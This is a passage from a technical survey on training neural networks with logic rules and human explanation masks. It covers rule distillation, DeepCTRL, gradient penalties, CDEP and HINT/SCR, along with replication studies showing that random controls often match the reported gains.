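Here r(x, y) is the truth value of the rule when x has label y, from 0 (broken) to 1 (satisfied), and C sets the strength of the rule. A label that satisfies the rule keeps its probability, and a label that breaks it completely has its probability multiplied by e^−C. The program then rescales the results to add up to 1. The formula exactly solves a trade-off between staying close to the network's own probabilities and breaking the rule as little as possible.

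For example, suppose the network gives "positive" a probability of 0.6, the correct label under the rule is "negative", and C = 2. The probability of "positive" is multiplied by e^−2, which reduces it to about 0.08, while "negative" stays at 0.4. After rescaling so that the two sum to 1, the teacher's probability for "negative" is 0.4/0.48, or about 0.83.

In practice the rule is softer than this, because the sentiment of B has to be judged, and Hu and colleagues use the network itself to do it. If the network gives the B clause alone a probability s of being positive, the rule's truth value is (1 + s)/2 for the positive label and (2 − s)/2 for the negative one. With s = 0.1 these are 0.55 and 0.95. If the network also gives the whole sentence a 0.6 probability of being positive, then at C = 6, the strength used in the experiments, the teacher gives it a 0.88 probability of being negative.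 If the network misjudges B, the mistake carries over to the teacher.

The network being trained is the student. Its loss has two parts:

(1 − π) · (loss against the true label) + π · (loss against the teacher's probabilities).

The program rebuilds the teacher from the current student at every step. The weight on the teacher's outputs, π, starts at 0 and grows as 1 − 0.95^t, where t is the number of passes through the training data, so it reaches about 40% after ten passes. Training a student on a teacher's outputs is called distillation.

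One can also use the rule without distillation, by training a network on labels alone and applying the teacher formula to its outputs at prediction time, a step called projection. Projection applies the rule to every prediction the rule covers, whatever the network has learned, while distillation is supposed to build the rule into the weights so that the student can follow it without applying the formula at prediction time.

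On a standard set of film-review sentences, Hu and colleagues reported 87.2% accuracy for the network trained on labels alone, 87.9% with projection, 88.8% with distillation and 89.3% with both. By these figures, most of the benefit came from training on the rule.

### A hundred random seeds

Krishna, Jyothi and Iyyer (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Encoding Logic Rules in Sentiment Classification*, suspected that the figures depended on the random seed, the number that fixes a network's starting weights and other arbitrary choices. They trained the plain network 100 times on whole sentences, changing only the seed, and its accuracy ranged from 83.47% to 87.20%. That 3.7-point spread is more than twice the gain Hu and colleagues had credited to distillation.

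They then took the code that Hu and colleagues had published, kept its settings, and ran all four combinations of distillation and projection with 100 seeds each:

| Trained on | Rule applied at prediction | Accuracy reported by Hu and colleagues | Average over 100 seeds | Average on "A but B" sentences only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | No | 87.2% | 87.66% | 80.25% |
| Labels and teacher | No | 88.8% | 87.97% | 82.17% |
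| Labels | Yes | 87.9% | 88.73% | 89.56% |
| Labels and teacher | Yes | 89.3% | 88.77% | 89.13% |

Almost all of the gain came from projection, which applies the rule at prediction time. Projection alone added 1.07 points on average, while distillation alone added 0.31, not 1.6. On the sentences that the rule covers, about one in nine of the test set, projection added 9.31 points and distillation 1.92. Adding distillation to projection made results on those sentences slightly worse.

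Some of the 1.92 points may reflect a small real effect of training on the rule. But Krishna and colleagues also repeated the comparison with training on whole sentences only, leaving out the labelled phrases that Hu and colleagues had included, and distillation then raised accuracy on "A but B" sentences by just 0.35 points. The difference between the distilled and plain networks did not pass their strict significance test, though projection did.

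Krishna and colleagues also measured how far each network was from satisfying the rule. If a network had fully learned the rule, applying the formula to its outputs would change them very little. They measured this change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, which is zero when the sets are identical. Averaged over all "A but B" sentences and all seeds, the divergence was 0.27 for the plain network and 0.26 for the distilled one, so training on the rule had hardly brought the network any closer to following it.

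The method may partly explain this. A sentence without "but" satisfies the rule whatever its label, so the teacher's probabilities equal the student's and carry no information about the rule. Only 11% of the training sentences and 3.5% of the training phrases had the "A but B" form, and even for those the student already had the correct label.

Hu and colleagues report a similar pattern in their other experiment, where the network tagged the names of people, places and organisations in text, with rules about which tags may follow which. On a score that penalises both missed names and false alarms, the plain network got 89.55. Distillation raised this to 89.80, and applying the rules at prediction as well raised it to 91.11. They attribute the gap between the last two scores to the rules, which connect neighbouring tags and so work best when the program chooses the tags jointly.

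### Learning the rule from text instead

Krishna and colleagues found a better way than the rule to improve the network on "but" sentences. They replaced its word representations with those of ELMo, a language model trained on a large body of text. ELMo represents each word differently depending on the words around it. Average accuracy rose from 85.98% to 88.89% overall and from 78.69% to 86.51% on "A but B" sentences. The divergence from the rule fell to 0.13, half that of the distilled network, and projection no longer gave a significant gain.

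Krishna and colleagues conclude that ELMo learned the rule implicitly. ELMo did make the network's answers agree with the rule more often, but a network can agree with the rule without relying on it. For example, it can label an "A but B" sentence correctly by picking up negative words in A. A direct test would replace the B clause with one of the opposite sentiment and check whether the answer changes.

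The rule is also less reliable than it looks. Krishna and colleagues asked nine people to rate each "but" sentence as negative, neutral or positive, and many ratings were close to the middle. For example, seven of the nine rated "the fight scenes are fun, but it grows tedious" as neutral. As they removed the more ambiguous sentences, the benefit of projection shrank. On the clearest sentences, where the average rating was within 0.15 of either end of a 0-to-1 scale, projection lowered accuracy. The rule seems to have worked mainly by settling ambiguous cases.

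### Rules with adjustable strength

When a rule holds only some of the time, it helps to be able to reduce its influence. Hu and colleagues' parameter C adjusts that influence in projection, but a rule taught during training usually has a fixed strength. *Controlling Neural Networks with Rule Representations* (Seo, Arık and colleagues, 2021) introduced DeepCTRL, which lets the user choose the strength at prediction time without retraining.

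A DeepCTRL network has two encoders, sub-networks that each turn the input into a list of numbers. The program multiplies the rule encoder's list by α and the data encoder's list by 1 − α, joins them, and passes the result to a final sub-network that makes the prediction. The loss uses the same α:

α · L_rule + ρ(1 − α) · L_task.

L_task measures errors on the labels, L_rule measures how badly the prediction breaks the rule, and ρ puts the two on a similar scale. During training the program draws a new α for each batch of examples, usually close to 0 or 1, so that each encoder specialises. At prediction time the user sets α.

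Seo and colleagues first tried this on a simulated double pendulum with friction. The network had to predict the pendulum's next position and speed. The rule was that the pendulum's energy cannot increase, which is a law of physics that always holds, and the penalty was the size of any increase. They raised α until more than 90% of predictions on a validation set (examples set aside for choosing settings) satisfied the rule. On the test set, 80.2% of DeepCTRL's predictions satisfied it, so about one in five still broke it. An ordinary network with a fixed penalty for breaking the rule, tuned to the same standard, reached 71.6%.

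Other rules, such as "sales fall when the price rises", have no formula to penalise. For these, the program slightly raises the price in an example, predicts again, and adds a penalty if predicted sales go up. In shop data, the rule reduced prediction errors for products whose sales clearly fell when prices rose. For products with a weaker link, a network without the rule was slightly more accurate. When Seo and colleagues applied a trained network to products whose sales tended to rise with price, the best value of α, the strength of the rule, was 0.

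For medical records, the rule was that higher blood pressure means a higher risk of heart disease. Seo and colleagues trained on a group of patients for whom the rule was unhelpful, then tested on groups that fitted the rule better. Raising α reduced errors, and the best value was close to 1 for the group that fitted the rule best and about 0.5 for a group that fitted it less well.

Changing α is a partial test of reliance, since it shows how much the predictions depend on what the rule encoder learned. EBNN's accuracy weighting set the strength of each slope automatically, but a DeepCTRL user has to find the right α for new data and may have no labels to check it against. In the pendulum experiment, the share of predictions that satisfied the rule was a good substitute for labels, because the α at which 60% of predictions satisfied it also gave the smallest errors on both validation and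 test data.

### Satisfying a rule without learning what it was for

Recent work has measured how often networks break known rules on new data. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) covers 18 tasks whose true rules are known. Networks trained without rules satisfied them in fewer than 70% of cases on seven of the tasks, and in only 11% on sudoku. The study also added rules written by language models as a penalty during training. Only one of the resulting formulas made a network less consistent with the true rules. But a penalty does not guarantee that a network will follow the rules. *Position* (2026), a paper on networks that solve constraint problems, reports that solvers with near-perfect scores on familiar problems broke constraints when the difficulty changed. Extra computation at prediction time reduced the violations but did not eliminate them.

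A network can also satisfy a rule without learning what the rule is meant to teach. Takemura and Inoue (2026) study this problem in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*. In one task with images of handwritten digits, they removed every label for the digit 6 and supplied a rule instead: if an image looks like a 9 when turned upside down, it is a 6. A network can satisfy this rule perfectly by never classifying an upside-down image as a 9. The "if" part is then never true, and the network learns nothing about 6s.

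In another task, the network receives pairs of digits and learns only from their sums. The training pairs are 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. A network that reads 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3 still gets every sum right, since 3 + 2 = 5 and 3 + 3 = 6. Given a new pair, 3 and 4, it would compute 2 + 3 and answer 5 instead of 7. Checking its arithmetic would not reveal the error, because it adds correctly but misreads the digits.

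Takemura and Inoue address this by tying each output of the network to exactly one statement in the rules, such as "the first image is a 2 and the second is a 3", so that a violation corrects the output responsible. Earlier methods let a network satisfy a rule by spreading its probability over several readings. In their experiments, the new method significantly reduced both kinds of shortcut. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) argues that changing the architecture alone cannot rule out such shortcuts, because they arise partly from what the rules and the data leave undetermined. In the addition task, only three readings of the digits fit all four sums, and only the correct one reads a 2 as a 2, so a few labelled pictures of a 2 could be enough to identify it.

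## Penalising a network for using features a person marked irrelevant

It is often easier to mark the part of an example that justifies its label, or a part that is irrelevant to it, than to write a precise rule for a whole class of inputs. Early work on text used such marks to give relevant words more influence. Most later work on images has instead penalised networks for using regions marked as irrelevant.

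### Highlighted words in film reviews

In *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) worked with 1,800 film reviews already labelled positive or negative. In each review, one of the researchers highlighted the phrases, usually eight or nine, that would best persuade someone to see or avoid the film.

Their classifier was a support vector machine, which is simpler than a neural network. It gives each word a weight and adds up the weights of the words in a review, and a total above zero means a positive review. Training looks for small weights that put each review on the correct side of zero by a fixed margin, with a charge for reviews that miss it. For each highlight, Zaidan and colleagues added a contrast example, a copy of the review without the highlighted phrase. The classifier then had to be more confident about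 the original than about the copy. For a positive review this means

w · x − w · v ≥ μ,

where w · x is the total for the review, w · v is the total for the copy, and μ is a margin that they tuned on other reviews. The two texts differ only in the highlighted phrase, so its words must together add at least μ to the total. As with the labels, the classifier can miss this margin at a cost.

With 1,600 training reviews, the highlights raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%, which removed about a third of the errors. Highlighting only half of the reviews gave 91.7%. In a separate timing study, three of four annotators took about twice as long when they marked highlights as well as labels, and the fourth took more than four times as long. If highlighting doubles the annotation time, 800 highlighted reviews take as long as 1,600 reviews with labels only. The 800 gave 89.3% accuracy, against 88.5%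 for the 1,600, so the highlights roughly made up for the extra time. Highlighting only half of the 800 was more efficient, giving 89.2% in three quarters of the time.

The highlights did not contain all the useful evidence. An ordinary classifier trained only on the highlighted phrases did worse than one trained on the reviews with those phrases removed. *Automatically Generating Annotator Rationales to Improve Sentiment Classification* (2010) reports that highlights chosen by a program were just as helpful as human ones. This suggests that the gain did not depend on knowledge only a person could supply, although the program was designed to pick informative text, so the comparison was not a test of random explanations. Zaidan and Eisner (2008), in *Modeling Annotators*, took another approach and modelled how an annotator who knew the correct weights would choose what to highlight, so that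 the learner could infer the weights from the highlights.

Highlighting relevant words does not stop a classifier from also using irrelevant features, as in the two-feature example. To prevent this, a person has to mark the irrelevant features.

### The gradient penalty, term by term

In *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, Ross (2018) quotes a story about a father who teaches his son what a sports car is by pointing out examples from a motorway bridge. The boy concludes that sports cars are red. He might realise his mistake after seeing enough cars, but his father could also tell him that the colour doesn't matter.

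Ross and colleagues had proposed a way to give a network this kind of information in their 2017 paper. A person marks some features of a training example as irrelevant, and training then penalises large slopes for those features. The loss has three terms, in which n runs over the examples, k over the classes and d over the features:

- **Right answers:** Σ −y_nk · log ŷ_nk. This is the usual loss for classification. The label y_nk is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and ŷ_nk is the probability that the network gives to class k.
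- **Right reasons:** λ₁ · Σ (A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σₖ log ŷ_nk)². The mask A_nd is 1 if the person marked feature d as irrelevant in example n, and 0 otherwise. For each marked feature, the program takes the slope of the summed log-probabilities and squares it. Unmarked features add nothing.
- **Regularisation:** λ₂ · Σ θᵢ². This is weight decay, a small charge for large weights anywhere in the network.

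Ross and colleagues found that penalising slopes of log-probabilities worked better than penalising slopes of the probabilities themselves. The two-class case suggests a reason. Suppose the network computes a score z and turns it into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^−z). The slope of p is p(1 − p) times the slope of z, so at p = 0.99 it is only about 1% as large. A network could escape a penalty on that slope simply by becoming more confident. The summed log-probabilities have a slope of (1 − 2p) times that of z, which at p = 0.99 is still 98% as large. (It does fall to zero at p = 0.5, where the network is undecided.)

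The penalty strength λ₁ is hard to choose. Developers usually pick such settings by accuracy on held-out data, but if those data contain the same shortcut, a network that uses it may score best. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms of the loss are about the same size. If λ₁ is far too high, the labels have little effect on training and the network guesses.

They considered enlarging the slopes of relevant features instead, but decided against it because a network that already predicts with high confidence should have small slopes, even for features that matter, and because nobody knows in advance how large the slopes should be. Explanation-based neural network learning could fit non-zero slopes because its domain theory computed a value for each one, whereas a person who marks part of a picture supplies no values. The gradient penalty fits slopes to a target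 of zero for marked features and sets no target for the rest.

Ross and colleagues preferred a penalty to deleting the marked features, though deletion would be simpler, because people make mistakes when marking features. With a penalty, the network can still use a wrongly marked feature if the labels strongly support it.

### The two-feature example solved

For the two-feature network, the slopes are just the weights, so a person who marks x₂ as irrelevant adds a penalty on w₂². With both features equal to 1, training minimises

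(w₁ + w₂ − 1)² + λw₂².

Neither term can be negative, and both are zero only when w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. Training therefore ends at (1, 0), the correct rule, wherever it starts and however small λ is. If the person marks the wrong feature as irrelevant, training ends at (0, 1) just as reliably. The size of λ matters more in cases like the pneumonia data, where avoiding the shortcut means losing some accuracy on the training data.

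Now suppose the marks are random, with x₁ marked in half of the examples and x₂ in the other half. On average, each weight gets half of the penalty, so training minimises

(w₁ + w₂ − 1)² + (λ/2)(w₁² + w₂²).

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each weight is zero:

2(w₁ + w₂ − 1) + λw₁ = 0
2(w₁ + w₂ − 1) + λw₂ = 0

Subtracting one equation from the other gives w₁ = w₂, and substituting this back gives 2/(4 + λ) for each weight. For λ = 1, both weights are 0.4, so the random marks have shrunk the weights without selecting a feature. The network outputs 0.8 on the training input (1, 1) and 0.4 on the test input (1, 0), and the correct answer to both is 1.

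They have also removed the influence of the starting weights. Networks trained with random marks would all agree with one another but be wrong, so agreement between networks does not prove that they learned the intended rule.

A gradient penalty can help on real data even when the explanations behind it contain no useful information. Harris Drucker and Yann Le Cun showed in 1992 that penalising a network's gradients with respect to all its inputs can improve its accuracy on new examples. Tests of the penalty therefore need a control with random explanations, to check whether the human explanations add anything.

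### The first experiments

In the tiny coloured images described earlier, the network always learned the rule about matching corners instead of the one about the top row. When Ross and colleagues marked the corners as irrelevant, it learned the top-row rule. This took about 1,000 annotated images, or 5% of the training data, but 50 were enough if every training batch included them.

Masks could also reduce the amount of data needed. Without them, the network needed almost 10,000 images to reach 95% accuracy. With everything except the corners marked as irrelevant, it needed fewer than 100. But marking only the corners as irrelevant lowered accuracy on small training sets, perhaps because the top-row rule is harder to learn.

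The main test was Decoy MNIST, the dataset of handwritten digits described earlier, in which a grey patch reveals the correct label during training. With the patches marked as irrelevant, test accuracy rose from 55% to about 96%, the same as for an identical network trained and tested on digits without patches.

Ross and colleagues tested reliance more directly in another experiment, where they joined measurements of flowers to measurements of breast tumours so that either set could predict the label. An ordinary network scored 92%, but only 81% when they removed the flower measurements from the test data. A network trained with the flower measurements marked as irrelevant scored almost the same with and without them.

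They also tried the penalty without any human marks. They trained a network, marked the features with its largest slopes as irrelevant, and trained another with the penalty. On Decoy MNIST, one repetition recovered full accuracy. A person still has to inspect the resulting networks to decide which one uses the right features.

### Colour, skin and sugar beet

In these experiments, the shortcut had its own features, so a mask could cover it exactly. The boy's mistake about sports cars is different because a car's colour and shape are in the same place. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019) built a version of this problem in *Interpretations are Useful*. They gave each handwritten digit its own colour in training and inverted the colours in the test. A network trained on labels alone got 0.2% of the test digits right, and so did one trained with the gradient penalty, although random guessing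 would get 10%.

Rieger and colleagues' method, contextual decomposition explanation penalisation (CDEP), can penalise groups of features as well as single ones. It follows a chosen group through the network, splitting the result at each layer into the part that comes from the group and the part that comes from everything else. The loss then penalises the group's final contribution if it differs from a target, such as zero. For the coloured digits, they penalised the contributions of single pixels, which can carry only colour, but not those of larger groups, which can also carry shape. Accuracy rose to 31.0%, so the network had begun to use shape but still misclassified most digits.

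CDEP also needs less memory during training. The gradient penalty more than doubles the memory needed, because the program has to differentiate the gradients a second time.

Rieger and colleagues also tested both methods on photographs of skin. About half of the benign images contained coloured patches, such as plasters, and none of the cancerous ones did. The researchers found the patches automatically by their unusual colour. They measured success by AUC, the probability that the network ranks a random cancerous image above a random benign one, on test images without patches:

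| Training | AUC |
|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.87 |
| Labels only, without the training images that had patches | 0.88 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.75 |
| CDEP | 0.89 |

The gradient penalty clearly hurt performance here, though memory limits forced Rieger and colleagues to use small batches and kept them from tuning it thoroughly. CDEP did best, but it beat discarding the images with patches by only 0.01.

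*Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020) describes a shortcut that nobody had planned. The researchers trained a network to recognise a fungal disease in discs cut from sugar beet leaves, using images that record many more wavelengths than ordinary photographs. It scored 99%, which seemed too good for such a difficult task. Maps of the image regions important to its predictions showed that it recognised infected leaves largely by the agar gel beneath them, which reflected light differently from the gel under healthy leaves.

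A plant biologist judged that the background was never a valid reason for a classification, so the researchers penalised the network for using anything outside the leaf. They applied the penalty to gradients at the last convolutional layer instead of at individual pixels. This layer is a coarse grid that records which visual patterns the network has found and where. Accuracy on ordinary test images fell from 99% to 95%. Some loss was to be expected, since the gel in the background did predict the label in these data.

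Schramowski and colleagues had no test images without the shortcut, so they altered the reason at prediction time by replacing the background in the images they had. When they filled the background with its own average colour, the original network scored 81% and the corrected one 87%. When they used the average colour of the whole image, the original network fell to 50%, no better than chance, and the corrected one scored 82%. The corrected network clearly depended less on the gel. It still lost 8 to 13 points when the background changed, although part of that loss may be because the edited images looked unnatural. With ordinary colour photographs, no setting of the penalty made the network ignore the background completely.

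The same researchers tried a simpler method on pictures of clothes with decoy patches. They added copies of each training image with the same label but a patch of random shade. These counterexamples serve the same purpose as the extra training input (1, 0) in the two-feature example. Accuracy rose from 48% to 82% with one copy per image and to 85% with three, matching the gradient penalty. When people know how to change an irrelevant feature without changing the label, ordinary training on altered examples can work as well as a special loss.

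### Correct masks against arbitrary ones

*A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) compared six methods on the same data. The gradient penalty raised accuracy on Decoy MNIST from 78.9% to 98.8%, and on the pictures of clothes from 58.3% to 89.4%, which matched training without patches. It needed only a few dozen masks to overcome the patch in the digits. Masks that covered only half of the patch worked nearly as well as complete ones.

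They also ran a version of the random-explanation control, using masks that covered a small rectangle at the top or bottom edge of the image, away from both the patch and the object. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with training on labels alone:

| Method | Digits, correct masks | Digits, arbitrary masks | Clothes, correct masks | Clothes, arbitrary masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
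| Gradient penalty on pixels | +19.9 | +3.3 | +31.1 | +1.4 |
| Gradient penalty on the last convolutional layer | +18.5 | −4.2 | +20.3 | +7.9 |
| CDEP | +18.2 | +17.8 | +18.4 | +12.2 |
| Counterexamples | +20.0 | +0.3 | +29.4 | −1.2 |

Most of the gain from the gradient penalty on pixels came from marking the right place. On the digits, CDEP improved almost as much with arbitrary masks as with correct ones, so most of its gain there must have had another cause. This also casts some doubt on its narrow lead on the skin images, where Rieger and colleagues did not test arbitrary masks.

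This control is milder than the random marks in the two-feature example, which fell on features that mattered. Its rectangles usually covered blank background, where the penalty had little to suppress. The result shows that the mask's position matters, but it doesn't show what would happen if random masks often covered the digit.

None of the six methods improved accuracy on skin images over the 88.4% that the network reached with labels alone. But the maps revealed another likely shortcut, the dark corners of some photographs. A network that can no longer use one irrelevant feature may use another, because the penalty applies only to features that someone has marked. Friedrich and colleagues also tested HINT, which rewards attention to relevant regions, but it did not change accuracy on the clothing images.

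The penalty also had a larger effect on the kind of map it was applied to than on other kinds. Friedrich and colleagues measured how much of the grey patch each kind of map highlighted. In maps made from slopes, the gradient penalty reduced this from 23% to zero. In maps made by LIME, a method that hides parts of an image to see how the prediction changes, it reduced this only from 60% to 32%. Both reductions were measured on the same network, which classified 98.8% of the test images correctly after training with the penalty.

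Text classifiers show a similar gap between the training signal and what the model uses. According to Hartmann and Sonntag, the most common way to use highlights on text is to penalise a mismatch between the highlighted words and the model's importance scores. *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (2024) found that this did not generally make models rely on the highlighted words. Some models improved on text from other domains, but closer agreement with the highlights did not predict which ones. Forcing more reliance on those words with a stricter constraint lowered accuracy on other domains.

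### Why a slope at one point can mislead

A slope measures how the output responds to a very small change in a feature. In Decoy MNIST, the patch has only ten shades in training, one for each digit. A network's output could be flat around each of these shades but change sharply between them, like a staircase. Its slopes with respect to the patch would then be zero at the training examples, so it would incur no penalty, even though it could identify every digit from the patch.

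Steep steps usually require large weights, so weight decay makes such a solution less likely. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, argue that the gradient penalty needs heavy weight decay for this reason, and that it pays a price, because weight decay also holds back what the network learns from relevant features. They replace the slope at a single point with the largest slope nearby:

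λ · max ‖m ⊙ ∇f(x + m ⊙ ξ)‖, over all changes ξ of size at most ε.

Here m is the mask of irrelevant features, ∇f is the list of all the slopes, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The program varies only the marked features and penalises the steepest slope it finds. If that slope is at most δ, changing the marked features by a total of ε can change the output by at most δε. For the staircase, a large enough ε would reach the steps between the shades.

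Finding the true maximum is impractical for a large network. Ghitu and colleagues therefore approximate it by trying random changes, searching uphill for the steepest slope, or calculating an upper limit on the slope. On three real-world datasets, their approach was on average six percentage points more accurate than the best earlier methods. It worked with masks on only a fifth of the training examples.

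### Matching internal features instead

Tao and Shokri found that the gradient penalty rarely beat training on labels alone. One explanation they give is that importance maps do not reliably show which features a network uses. The other is that the two parts of the loss can pull the weights in opposite directions, which slows training or leads it to a poor solution.

Their alternative marks what is relevant, such as the point of a fox's triangular head, and compares features inside the network instead of slopes. They divide an image network into a feature extractor and a classifier and insert an extra layer between them. Training then alternates between two steps:

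1. **Learn the label.** The program updates the whole network with the ordinary loss.
2. **Match the features.** It makes a copy of the image in which everything outside the mask is blank, and runs the feature extractor on both versions. It then adjusts only the inserted layer, so that the features of the full image become more like those of the masked copy.

Since the second step leaves the rest of the network alone, it does not compete directly with the labels. To check what the networks had learned, Tao and Shokri used transfer tests, in which new shapes obey the same rule. One was the test with bare triangles and circles described earlier. For the other, they trained networks to tell whether a triangle points up or down and tested them on pentagons, which they made by cutting a vertical slice from the middle of each triangle. The accuracies are averages over 30 networks:

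| Training images | Transfer test | Labels only | Gradient penalty | Feature matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 foxes and cats | Triangles and circles | 0.587 | 0.616 | 0.772 |
| 1,000 foxes and cats | Triangles and circles | 0.846 | 0.822 | 0.916 |
| 50 triangles | Pentagons | 0.713 | 0.596 | 0.833 |

With 50 foxes and cats, the standard deviation across networks was about 0.12 both with labels only and with the gradient penalty, so the difference of 0.029 could easily be chance. Feature matching had a much clearer lead and a standard deviation of only 0.037. But these masks do not suit the gradient penalty well. They mark a small part of the head that is enough to decide the label, so unmarked parts can be informative too, whereas Ross and colleagues had marked features that were irrelevant.

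Feature matching did not stop the networks from using shortcuts. Tao and Shokri added a square to each training image, in the top left corner for foxes and the top right for cats, and tested the networks on images without squares. With 1,000 training images, networks trained on labels alone scored 0.601, those trained with the gradient penalty 0.605, and those trained with feature matching 0.728. Feature matching had scored 0.903 when the training images had no squares. Tao and Shokri acknowledge that their method cannot force a network to rely only on the right reasons.

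Their datasets are also small and simple. The foxes, cats and triangles are grey geometric drawings 64 pixels wide, and the networks that learned from them had only three convolutional layers. The only photographs were of two similar bird species, the indigo bunting and the blue grosbeak, which differ mainly in beak size. With 60 training photographs, labels alone gave 0.684, the gradient penalty 0.749 and feature matching 0.860. These experiments do not show how the method would perform on a large network with many classes.

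Tao and Shokri argue that masks are good value, but by their own figures this depends on the size of the training set. They put the price of a label at 1.2 cents and that of a mask at 3.6 cents, so an image with both costs 4.8 cents. On foxes and cats, 50 images with masks gave about the same accuracy as 500 with labels only, and cost $2.40 instead of $6. But 500 images with masks did about as well as 1,500 with labels only, and cost $24 instead of $18. Using labels only requires more images, which are often not available for a rare disease or a new product.

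## Showing image-question models where to look, and the test with random regions

The gradient penalty requires someone to mark what is irrelevant. For a question about a photograph, it is often easier to mark what is relevant, such as the food when the question is what a man is eating. Two methods from 2019 used marks of relevant regions to train networks that answer questions about images, and both raised accuracy on a shifted test by at least seven points. A year later, Shrestha and colleagues got the same gains with random marks.

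### Answering without the picture

In visual question answering, a network receives an image and a question and chooses from a fixed list of a thousand or more answers. Most experiments below used a network called UpDn. An object detector first picks out regions of the image, typically 36, and describes each with a list of numbers. UpDn gives each region an attention weight that depends on the question, computes the weighted sum of the lists, and combines it with the question to score every answer.

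A network can often guess the answer to a question about an image from the question's wording alone. Wu and Mooney (2019), in *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering*, give the example of questions that begin with "What sport". About 40% have the answer "tennis", so networks tend to learn to answer "tennis" whatever the image shows. This habit scores well on an ordinary test, where the same answers are common.

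Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, built a dataset called VQA-CP (for "changing priors") in which the habit fails. They grouped questions by their opening words and their answer. "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" are in the same group if both answers are "white", but in different groups if one is "white" and the other is "black". They then put each whole group into either the training set or the test set. Both sets have the same kind of photographs, and only the usual answers differ. The best network they tried scored 59.7% on the original data and 36.3% on VQA-CP.

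### HINT and SCR

Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Taking a HINT*, used maps of human attention that other researchers had collected. People saw a blurred photograph and a question, and sharpened parts of the photograph until they could answer. These maps covered about 6% of the data. The human importance of a region is

s = E_in / (E_in + E_out),

where E_in is the average strength of the map inside the region and E_out is the average outside it. The network's importance for a region is the sum of the slopes of the correct answer's score with respect to the numbers that describe the region.

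The two kinds of importance have different scales, so HINT compares only their order, and nobody has to decide how large a slope should be. For every pair of regions that the network ranks the wrong way round, the program adds the difference between the network's two importances to the loss. Suppose people rank a ball above a bat and the bat above the crowd, and the network's importances are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.3. The network has the ball and the bat in the wrong order, which adds 0.3 to the loss, and the ball and the crowd, which adds 0.2, for a total of 0.5. The loss also includes the usual term for the answer.

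Selvaraju and colleagues first tried a simpler method than HINT, training UpDn's attention weights to match the human maps. Accuracy on VQA-CP stayed at about 39%, because the layers after the attention step can still produce answers that don't depend on the regions it selects. HINT raised accuracy from 39.5% to 46.7%, and they concluded that the network trained with it based its answers on the regions people had used.

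Wu and Mooney noticed that a wrong answer can depend on the right region. Their example is a photograph of a man eating a banana. The network answered "hot dog", which was common in training, and the banana was the region that most influenced that answer. Their method, self-critical reasoning (SCR), adds two penalties to the loss:

- **For the correct answer**, the program finds the most influential region among those that people marked. It charges for any unmarked region with a larger slope.
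- **For wrong answers** that score higher than the correct one, it charges for depending on that same key region more than the correct answer does. The charge is Σ w(a) · [S(a) − S(correct)], where S(a) is the slope of answer a for the key region, and w(a) is small for answers close in meaning to the correct one, such as "cattle" for "cow".

The baseline scored 39.7% on VQA-CP. SCR raised this to 49.5% using image regions chosen by matching the nouns in written human explanations to objects in the image. With only the nouns in the question and answer, it still reached 48.5%, so about nine tenths of the gain did not require human explanations.

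### The same gain from random regions

Shrestha and colleagues started from a trained UpDn network, which scored 84.0% on the VQA-CP training set and 40.1% on the test set. They trained it further with HINT or SCR, replacing the human importance scores in several ways. To invert a score they subtracted it from 1, so that the regions people had ignored came first. For the random versions they drew each score at random, either once or afresh on every pass through the data. The figures are averages over five runs:

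| Regions used in training | HINT, test | HINT, training set | SCR, test | SCR, training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 48.2% | 73.9% | 49.1% | 75.9% |
| Inverted | 48.0% | 71.2% | 49.2% | 75.7% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 72.0% | 49.1% | 70.0% |
| Random, redrawn on every pass | 48.1% | 71.9% | 49.2% | 69.6% |

Within each method, none of the differences between test scores was statistically significant. Networks trained on human regions and those trained on inverted or random ones were both right or both wrong on 89% to 92% of the test questions. This overlap is less striking given that the networks trained on human regions agreed with the untreated baseline on 84% to 86%, and networks trained on the two kinds of random regions agreed with each other on 97%. The human regions seem to have changed some answers without making more of them correct.

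The human regions did have some effect on what the networks depended on. Shrestha and colleagues counted a correct answer as properly grounded if the region with the largest slope was among the three most relevant regions according to people. By this measure, networks trained on human regions did better than those trained on inverted or random ones, but only 29.8% of correct answers were properly grounded with HINT and 19.8% with SCR.

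### How forgetting raises the score

Accuracy on the training set fell by 8 to 14 points in every version. Shrestha and colleagues argue that a network that really used the image would do well on both the training and test sets, and that these networks improved on the test set because the extra training weakened their memory of the usual answers. The fall alone would not prove this, since any network that stops using a useful shortcut can be expected to lose some training accuracy, but together with the results from random regions it makes the explanation convincing.

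Suppose the answer to every question beginning "Is the person" is "no" in the training set and "yes" in the test set. A network that always answers "no" to these questions scores 100% on them in training and 0% in the test. If further training weakens this tendency until the network answers "yes" or "no" at random, it scores 50% on both. Its test score has risen by 50 points, although it uses the image no more than before.

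The results by question type fit this account. In VQA-CP, "no" is the more common answer in the training set, and "yes" is more common in the test set. Accuracy on yes/no questions rose from 41.1% to 65.2% with HINT and to 70.3% with SCR. On questions that need neither a yes or no nor a number, accuracy rose only from 47.2% to 47.5% with HINT and to 48.0% with SCR.

To check the explanation, Shrestha and colleagues tried a penalty that uses no regions. It charges the network for giving any answer a score above zero, even the correct one. Applied to a random 1% of the training examples, it raised test accuracy to 48.9%. In theory, this penalty should not change the network's answers at all. If an answer is correct for a fraction r of similar examples, the loss for its score p is

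−r log p − (1 − r) log(1 − p) − λ log(1 − p),

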